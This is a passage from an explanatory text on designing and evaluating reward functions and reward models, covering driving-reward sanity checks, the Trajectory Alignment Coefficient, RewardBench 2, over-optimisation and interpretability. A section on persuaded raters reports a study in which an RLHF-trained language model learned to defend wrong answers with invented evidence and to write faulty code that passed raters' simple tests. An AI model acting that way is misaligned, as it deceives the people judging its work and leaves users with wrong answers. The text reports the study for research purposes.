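All these measures compare a reward function with a target that the engineer must already have. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance measures for cases where the data include the true rewards, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rare outside benchmarks. The distances are also symmetrical. The EPIC distance between the kitchen reward and the study reward is 0.87 whichever one is the target. If the owner and her neighbour each used their own reward function as the target, they would get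 the same figure, and each would conclude that the other's was wrong. The strict definition of hackability is also symmetrical.

Engineers can test a world model without knowing the true transition probabilities, because every move a robot makes is evidence about them. But evidence about a target reward has to come from the person whose goals it represents.

Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to evaluate reward functions when the target reward function is unavailable. The first is to build a careful stand-in for the target from a large set of human data and compare other reward functions with it. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the target and a new reward function is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the new function is within 0.15 of the target, although someone still has to justify the 0.05. The second is to learn reward functions by several methods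 and see which ones cluster together, on the grounds that a result reached by several methods is more likely to be right. This should catch errors peculiar to one method, but not errors in the data they all share, such as the owner's mistake about the dark study.

Engineers can also evaluate a reward function without a target function by asking people to judge behaviour. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, for example, compares how a reward function ranks courses of behaviour with how a person ranks them.

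## Checks against human judgement in surveys and user studies

People who can't write down a target reward can often say which of two courses of behaviour, or *trajectories*, is better. Almost everyone would rather leave a car parked than have it set off and crash halfway. A reward function that gives the crash the higher return is flawed, and finding the flaw takes only some arithmetic and a comparison on which people agree.

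### Eight sanity checks for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied this test and seven others to reward functions from 19 published papers. These included every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue, plus some from respected venues on autonomous driving. They arbitrarily chose 10 for closer study and asked the researchers who wrote them for missing details.

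| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, that may change which policy is best | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Preference order | A higher return for behaviour that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | A return that favours driving at a crash rate people would not accept | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | No blatant cases |
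| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but doesn't affect the reward | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | A reward adjusted until the agent did well | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount, the length of a step or the like | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first five checks as a real problem and a failure on any of the last three as a warning. Some of the checks depend heavily on the person applying them. To look for missing attributes, the researchers listed what they thought mattered in driving, including fuel, the law and the passengers' experience, and they call this exercise highly subjective. Even an obvious attribute can be hard to quantify. A car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes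 half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the second.

The check on preference order needs much less judgement. One reward function that fails it comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracts 2 for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 for wrecking the car. On a 1 km trip, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway earns about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while a parked car earns 0. The function therefore ranks crashing halfway above staying parked, although an agent that can drive safely earns more, 1,003 points, by completing the trip.

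Only two of the nine functions rank the parked car above the crash. (The tenth paper's task had no collisions.) One of the two is for a car crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a parked car waits until the time limit of 20 seconds. The returns are then

$$\text{success: } 1 - 0.2 = 0.8 \qquad \text{parked: } -1 \qquad \text{crash halfway: } -10 - 0.1 = -10.1$$

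Let $p$ be the chance of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$0.8p - 10.1(1 - p) = -1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

About five safe crossings therefore make up for one crash. A car that crashed on one crossing in ten would receive more reward by driving than by staying parked. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is about one crash every 110 metres.

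For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would travel between crashes. None of the nine functions sets a stricter standard than that, and under the most cautious of them a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still break even. One of the nine was for a racing game, where road safety doesn't apply. The figures are rough and depend on details such as the time limit, but no reasonable change of assumptions closes a gap this large. For example, with the 60 seconds allowed at intersections with a blocked view, the penalty for waiting is 3 instead of 1, and fewer than two safe crossings make up for a crash.

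A stricter standard, such as a break-even rate of one crash per million crossings, would need a much larger crash penalty of about 1.8 million points. One objection is that a policy trained from scratch with such a penalty would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

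### Rewards that suit one learning method

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their reward functions. All eight had trained an agent, looked at the result, adjusted the reward and tried again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had also designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

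The danger is that the result may work only with the learning method that the designer happened to use. Let $M(r, D)$ be how well agents do at the real task, on average, after training on reward function $r$ with the algorithms and settings in $D$. Booth and colleagues call $r_1$ *overfit* to the settings $D_1$ if there is another reward function $r_2$ for which

$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad \text{but} \quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D)$$

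where $D$ covers a wider range of settings.

The test for overfitting used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this world assigns four rewards, for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The function [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the task's own score.

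Booth and colleagues trained agents on thousands of such functions, ranked the functions by the agents' total scores during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Change | Functions compared | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Discount from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
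| Discount from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm from PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Five other changes of algorithm | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A function's rank with one setting therefore barely predicted its rank with another. In the most extreme case, the function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] led to 232,055 hunger-free steps with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. The gap shrank in 30 further runs, as expected for a case chosen because it was extreme, but remained large.

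These scores measure how fast an agent learns as well as what it learns to do. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best, so part of the disagreement in the first three rows may reflect a change of goal. Even so, an engineer who sees an agent do well can't attribute its performance to the reward function alone.

### How experts design rewards

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research, studied its methods or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received a $10 bonus.

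A submitted function passed if its best policy, worked out by computer, did as well at the task as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, although the task was simple and the experts had to choose only four numbers.

According to Booth and colleagues, the main cause was that people graded each situation by how good it seemed. Of the experts, 83% reasoned this way, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which looks sensible because it gives the most for being neither hungry nor thirsty, but it fails when the food is far from the water. Suppose for simplicity that thirst always returns ten steps after a drink. If the food is 3 steps from the water, a round trip of 3 steps out at 0.5, 7 steps of eating at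 1 and 3 steps back at −0.05 averages 0.64 per step, more than the 0.5 for standing at the water and drinking. If the food is 9 steps away, there is time for only one step of eating, and the average falls to 0.27. The agent then does better to stay at the water and go hungry, which is much the same mistake that kept the robot in the hall.

Of the 22 experts who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfit their reward function. That is, a function they had tried earlier did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031. The 68% is harder to interpret than the 53%, because the test did not account for the algorithm and settings that each person had chosen. A final choice could therefore count as overfit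 even if it had not beaten the earlier function in the designer's own tests.

Both figures come from a single tiny world and a one-hour session. Designers of real systems have more time, but they have harder tasks and usually no exact score to check their work against.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The sanity check on preference order gives a yes or no for a single pair of trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned it into a score. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the reward function ranks the same set by return, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings:

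$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The items can also be gambles between trajectories, in which case the reward function ranks the gambles by expected return.

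In their example, a car can complete its trip, stay parked, crash, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of completing the trip and a 10% chance of crashing:

| | Return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four items make six pairs. The rankings agree on every pair except the gamble and the parked car, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the reward function had no penalty for a crash, it would tie the crash with the parked car, and the coefficient would fall to (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5), or about 0.55.

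Shaping doesn't affect the coefficient as long as the person compares trajectories with the same starting conditions. Unlike EPIC, the coefficient needs no target reward. But it tests a reward function only on the items in the ranking. A penalty of 91 for a crash brings the gamble's return down to −0.1 and raises the coefficient to a perfect 1, yet a car that crashed on 9% of its trips would still get a higher return than a parked one. The person would also have to rank a gamble with a lower risk to detect this.

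Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that differ widely. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories closely matched those based on 1,200, though an environment with rare disasters would probably require choosing the trajectories more carefully.

A user study tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. All of them could see a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. Without the coefficient, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% when a chart of the two rankings was added. They also reported less mental effort, 1.96 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.19.

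The researchers presented the ranking as a domain expert's, but they had generated it from the task's own score, and they used the same score to decide which agents were better. The study therefore shows that people make better use of a correct ranking when a computer summarizes the comparison. It doesn't test whether a real expert's ranking would be correct.

### Training on the coefficient

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task and real human judgements. In Lunar Lander, a simulated craft has to land between two flags, and the task's reward function has eight weights. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. Another 11 practitioners then tried to set the weights to match these preferences. All could see the returns their weights gave the clips, and six also saw the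 coefficient.

Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), but the groups were so small that one person could greatly change a group's average. In the group without the coefficient, which had five people, the standard error was also 20 percentage points. This is only possible if one person's weights worked nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did.

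Setting weights by hand also took a lot of work, with an average of 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore wrote a version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly, called *Soft-TAC*:

$$\text{average of } \; y \tanh\!\big(\alpha\,[G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)]\big)$$

Here $G$ is the return under the learned reward, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred trajectory $\tau_1$ and −1 if she preferred $\tau_2$. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and when $\alpha$ is large, the average almost equals the original coefficient.

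Training a reward model on comparisons usually involves the Bradley–Terry formula, with a penalty that keeps growing as the model gets a pair more badly wrong. The penalty is about 5 when the returns differ by 5 in the wrong direction, and about 10 when they differ by 10. With Soft-TAC and $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is about 2 in both cases, so pairs that the model gets badly wrong have little effect on training. This helps when the person's answer was a slip, but it could do harm if the answer was right and the pair was one of the few that showed a crash.

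Muslimani and colleagues prove that if every answer is more likely to be right than wrong, random errors in the answers don't change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC in the limit of large $\alpha$. The proof therefore doesn't cover consistent mistakes, such as the owner's mistake about the dark study.

In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The small gain in Hopper, where a simulated robot hops on one leg, could easily be due to chance too. In Reacher, the gain fell just short of statistical significance. The default reward functions for these three tasks gave much better results than either method.

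The clearest gains came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. When the researchers preferred whichever lap was faster, agents trained with Soft-TAC averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7 for the usual method. The researchers also trained agents on two opposite sets of preferences, one for aggressive driving and one for timid driving. The aggressive agents collided and left the track far more often, and the timid ones finished in worse positions. Soft-TAC could therefore teach either style.

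### Starting from objectives

Trajectory rankings can test a reward function, but someone must first decide which outcomes the function should measure. Two papers from the summer and autumn of 2026 tried to make that choice more systematic.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start with a list of aims and ask why each one matters until they reach more basic aims. For example, people avoid tolls to save money and avoid traffic to save time. The designer then chooses something measurable for each basic aim, such as the cost and duration of a trip, and uses a diagram of causes and effects to remove measurements that others already cover. Finally, a person answers questions about hypothetical trips, and the answers determine the weight of each measurement.

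Suppose only time and money matter to a passenger, and a minute is worth between nothing and £1 to her. If she would pay £5 to arrive ten minutes sooner, a minute is worth at least 50p. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so ten questions in all give the value to within about 0.1p. Shi and Knox use a version of this method to find many weights at once, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

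They support the framework with proofs but haven't tested it on people or trained an agent with it. The proofs assume that the person answers correctly and has a steady rate of exchange between her aims, which the owner of the delivery robot lacked. The method also never asks a question that earlier answers already settle. This is efficient, but no later answer can contradict a mistaken one. If a minute is worth 60p to the passenger and she gets the first question wrong, the estimate will end up just under 50p even if she answers all the others correctly.

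*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method designed to avoid running an untested policy just to collect examples for people to judge. One language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. Their conversation produces a short list of measurable features, written as code. For rules on pandemic lockdowns, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The method then creates trajectories by picking a value for each feature, collects judgements of which of two trajectories is better, and fits the feature weights to those judgements.

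The researchers tested EARS in simulations of a pandemic, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two known target rewards for each. They scored the learned functions by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on 500 simulator trajectories, using the target reward in place of a human judge. In one test, a language model read a realistic description of the aims and judged the invented pairs. For an insulin target that prioritises the patient's health, EARS scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote the reward function directly from the same description scored 0.27. Direct writing did better on one of the traffic targets, but neither method scored above 0.20 on that target, even with a description based on the target's own code.

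A separate test replaced the language model's judgements with simulated ones based on the target. These results may be too favourable, because the researchers had fitted the simulated judge to the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring.

No people judged trajectories in any of these tests, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people could make sense of invented trajectories that may be physically impossible. The meaning of a high score also depends on the target. One pandemic target favours strict lockdowns even when few people are infected. EARS scored 0.74 against that target, working from a realistic description, and a higher score would have meant a closer match to a policy that many people would reject.

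### Mistaken and conflicting judgements

Muslimani and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that the coefficient could mislead designers if the ranking doesn't reflect what the person wants. If the owner ranked the dark study as high as the kitchen, a reward function with the same mistake would get a perfect score.

Correcting such mistakes may not help when people want different things. Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi firms, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with an interest in how a car drives, and expect the right balance to vary by region. A passenger in a great hurry might rank the gamble above the parked car. The reward function in the example would then score 1 by her ranking and 0.67 by a pedestrian's. Muslimani and colleagues leave how to reconcile several experts to future work.

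Averaging the scores doesn't always help. If the owner and the neighbour rank trajectories in exactly opposite orders, a reward function disagrees with him on every pair where it agrees with her. Its two scores cancel, so every reward function has an average of 0.

Knox and colleagues suggest pricing each outcome by what people would pay for it and adding up the gains and losses of everyone affected. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If each crossing of the intersection were worth $1 in total to everyone involved, a car would have to make more than 11.6 million crossings per death to be worth running, even with no other costs. Prices give the owner and the neighbour a way to settle their dispute, but what people would pay depends partly on how much money they have. If he is richer than she is, the robot may go to the study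 even though she cares more about where it goes.

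## Experiments with reward models for language models

Companies that train chatbots collect many human judgements about which of two answers is better, and they usually fit a single reward model to all of them, including the mistaken and conflicting ones. Engineers can test the model by setting some comparisons aside and counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Several experiments have checked whether reward models that pass this test also produce good policies.

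### Fitting scores to comparisons

A reward model of this kind is typically a language model that engineers have altered to output one number, the score, instead of the next word. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the person's actual choice. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write this penalty as

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,r(\text{rejected}) - r(\text{chosen})}\big)$$

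Suppose a person prefers answer A to answer B, but the model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0. The model therefore gives her choice a probability of 38%, and the penalty is 0.97. The slope of the penalty is 0.62 for each score, equal to the probability the model gave to B. Raising A's score and lowering B's by that amount brings them to 1.12 and 0.38, which raises the probability of her choice to 68% and reduces the penalty to 0.39. Real training takes much smaller steps. It also adjusts the network's weights rather than the scores directly, so each comparison shifts the scores of other answers too.

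The comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change none of the predictions.

The penalty is the logarithmic score from weather forecasting, so engineers could use it to grade reward models on new comparisons. Most report *accuracy* instead, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) attributes its popularity mainly to the fact that it requires only people's preferences, not the target reward. Accuracy also makes reward models with different scales easy to compare. But it ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so giving the preferred answer 5 and the other 0 counts the same as giving them 0.01 and 0.

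### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an influential early experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. They used a large reward model in place of people to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. At first the policies' scores rose on both the small and large models. With more optimisation, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score peaked and then fell.

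One of their methods was *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model normally writes. $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains disappear. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true score peaks at $d = 2$, which means choosing from about 148 answers per prompt, and the whole gain is lost at $d = 4$, or about 24 million answers. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline.

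One would expect the decline given the proof that a low average error can leave high regret, because optimisation moves the policy towards answers that the comparisons rarely covered. Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that using several reward models together reduces the problem. Researchers have also continued to treat one reward model as the truth when testing others. This makes large experiments affordable, but it measures agreement with the chosen model, which may itself be flawed.

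### RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues wanted to predict how useful a reward model is without training a policy. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests that people had typed to chatbots. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | Typical wrong answer | Check on the labels |
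|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains a factual error | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, then people |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the wrong result | Majority vote, then people |
| Safety | 450 | Complies when it should refuse | Written criteria and people |
| Focus | 495 | Strays from the question | People checked the method, not each answer |
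| Ties | 102 | Is wrong where several answers would be right | People |

The last domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and it also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. This is the only domain in which the size of the gaps counts.

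The best reward model in the paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. To test whether such scores predict how well a reward model works in practice, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-N sampling.

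The link between benchmark scores and results after reinforcement learning was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The benchmark helped to identify the worst reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on it led to similar test averages. These were close to the 60.3 reached by a simpler method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

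Some reward models with top benchmark scores did far worse than that. They had been built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different version of the language model, although both versions come from the same base model. Results also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise engineers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model rather than download the reward model.

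### Scores that vary too little

Best-of-N sampling depends only on which answer gets the highest score, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow if its scores for the policy's answers barely vary.

The reason is visible in a simplified policy that has one adjustable number, called a *logit*, for each possible answer to a single prompt. A higher logit makes an answer more likely. Training changes the logit of answer $y$ at the rate

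$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - V\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the answer, $r(y)$ is its score and $V$ is the policy's average score. Suppose a policy gives a good, a middling and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is the right order. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, which puts the last two in the wrong order. The good answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.0033 with the first reward model and 0.21 with the second, so the less accurate model teaches about 63 times as fast.

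Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix this example, and many training methods rescale scores automatically. Rescaling across a whole batch of prompts helps less if scores vary widely between prompts but hardly at all between answers to the same prompt. The variation also depends on the policy. If a language model nearly always gives the same answer, its scores vary little, however widely the reward model separates other answers. The same reward model can therefore work well for training one language model and poorly for training another.

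### Errors that help

Shang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, showed that a wrong score can even speed up training. In one of their simulations, the policy gives the best answer 5% of the time, a mediocre answer 50% of the time and bad answers otherwise. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, which average 0 when weighted by these probabilities. The mediocre answer's logit rises at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the best answer's rises at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, so it has little variation to learn from.

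If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average drops to −0.9. The best answer's logit then rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while the mediocre answer's falls at 0.05, so the policy moves directly toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues proved that training with the correct reward can take longer than training with the wrong one by any amount of time, if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

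Other errors make little difference. An answer that scores below the policy's average generally becomes rarer, so it seldom matters how low its score is, unless it is actually the best answer. Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives also have little effect, though the longer the training, the rarer those answers have to be. The proofs cover a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a neural network, and they assume that the answers are unrelated. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning the mediocre answer may help the policy reach the best one.

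The researchers then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that forgives a wrong ranking if the rejected answers score below the policy's average. The new version usually predicted the improvement better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. When they measured accuracy on the prompts from RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the correlation with improvement was negative. A few of the reward models show how large the discrepancies were:

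| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 2.18 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 39.0 | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.01 |

The last four columns give each language model's change in true reward. RM-Gemma-2B scored little better than guessing on the benchmark, but it improved three of the four language models more than the benchmark's top scorer did. InternLM2 gave the best result of the 13 reward models on OLMo but made two of the other language models much worse. When a GPT model compared Llama 1B's answers from before and after training with InternLM2, it preferred the new ones less than 1% of the time, even though InternLM2 had correctly ranked 83% of answer pairs for the training prompts.

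These results make it hard to call one reward model better than another without naming the language model and the training method. They don't contradict the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found, which came from best-of-N sampling, mostly on questions with right answers, and from a much larger set of reward models.

The ranking also depends on which model is used as the ground truth. With ArmoRM as the ground truth, RM-Gemma-2B came third among the reward models for Llama 1B, and no Skywork model made the top four. With a Skywork model as the ground truth, the other five Skywork models took the top five places and RM-Gemma-2B came second to last. Results varied considerably between runs, so the exact order is unreliable, but reward models from the same family probably share preferences as well as knowledge.

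### Persuaded raters and personal preferences

Using people as the standard brings other problems. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a language model's answers were correct. Some questions were about long passages of text, and others asked for computer programs. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved more of its answers, but no more of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

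The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. The judges would presumably have done better with more time. But a reward model fitted to their hurried judgements would still score well when tested on more judgements of the same kind, like the one that learned to predict the owner's approval of the dark study.

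RewardBench 2, released the following year, partly avoids this by using programs or careful checks, rather than people's preferences, to label many answers. Its factuality labels still depend on two language models, which could both make the same mistake. The method also works best for questions where everyone should accept the same answer. Malik and colleagues deliberately made the safety questions conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do.

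*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests cases in which the right answer depends on who is asking. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met those criteria, giving the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. Both kinds scored above 4 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, though the answers that avoided the criteria consistently scored a little lower.

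The best reward model, again Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. In the main test the reward models were given no information about the user, so they could do better than chance only where personal wishes overlapped with general ones or where the rejected answer was worse for everybody. When two users want opposite things, as the owner and the neighbour do, a reward model that is given no information about who is asking must be wrong about one of them.

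The reward models became less accurate when given a user's past questions. Their accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria. A reward model can therefore serve different people to some extent, if it has useful information about them.

Ma and colleagues also claim that their benchmark predicts how well a reward model trains a policy. Its rank correlation with the results was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.14 or less for earlier personalised tests. But they compared only six reward models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.8 could be due to chance. The narrow margins of error they report apply to each reward model's accuracy on about a thousand questions, not to these correlations.

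### Reading what a reward model rewards

Because accuracy can conceal so much, some researchers have tried to find out directly what a reward model responds to. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) began with simple games in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. In one, an agent moved around a small grid and earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal square. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from pictures of the grid, then calculated which pixels most affected its output.

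The pattern suggested that the network had learned to give a reward whenever no goal was visible, because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. To check, the researchers drew images that never occur in the game. The network gave a reward close to 1 when the grid had no goal, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when the agent stood on one of two goals, leaving the other visible. In the Atari game Seaquest, a similar network had learned to base its rewards on the score display.

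These discoveries weren't enough to predict how a policy would behave. In a world with two goals, agents trained on the faulty grid reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would go to that object instead.

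In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a small reward model using 160,800 comparisons of texts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They had GPT-4 mark each text for 19 features, such as being harmless, eloquent or sexually explicit, and estimated how much each feature added to the score. Before the model was trained on these comparisons, being harmless lowered a text's score by 0.85 points, other things being equal. After training, it raised the score by 2.09 points, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence still added 0.81 points, although nobody had set out to reward it.

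After training, the reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the pairs, including 8% on which it had agreed before. GPT-4's labels matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with it throughout, but in only 34% of those where it had disagreed throughout. Some of those disagreements may therefore be due to mistakes by the human raters, although the reward model and GPT-4, both language models, could also share a bias. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone made the reward model disagree with people more often, which is harder to attribute to rater error.

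Because a fixed list of features can't reveal anything its makers didn't think of, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, have a language model propose the list. Their method, Obj-Disco, collects a policy's answers from several stages of training and finds the prompts where the objectives listed so far predict the reward worst. The language model looks at how the answers to those prompts changed and suggests further objectives in plain words. Obj-Disco picks the objective that most improves the prediction, and adds it if other language models score it consistently and it follows a regular trend during training.

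Chen and colleagues tested the lists by training new policies on them. These policies earned more than 90% of the original policies' reward. Human participants also judged which of four models' answers most resembled the original policy's. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's list most often, but only 36% of the time, compared with 27% for the best rival method and 21% for a model with no such training.

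The most practical test used a policy trained with a public reward model for helpfulness. One list of objectives included clarity in practical advice (with a weight of 0.35), longer answers (0.27), and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (only 0.08). A list could leave out an objective with such a small weight and still predict the reward well. Obj-Disco found at least one misaligned objective in 20 of 34 runs. A list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance did so in 15 runs, and asking a language model for a complete list in one go never did.

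An engineer who ran Obj-Disco once would have had about a 40% chance of missing the problem. The count also depends on the language model that classified objectives as misaligned. Someone building a research assistant for criminologists might want the permissiveness that the model flagged.

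## Evidence from rewards supplied by the environment or by automatic tests

A reward model trained on people's preferences can inherit their mistakes. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by rewarding something they can measure, such as a drop in a user's resting heart rate or a program that gives the right output. Actual outcomes then determine the agent's reward, just as they determine a world model's score.

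### Grounded rewards

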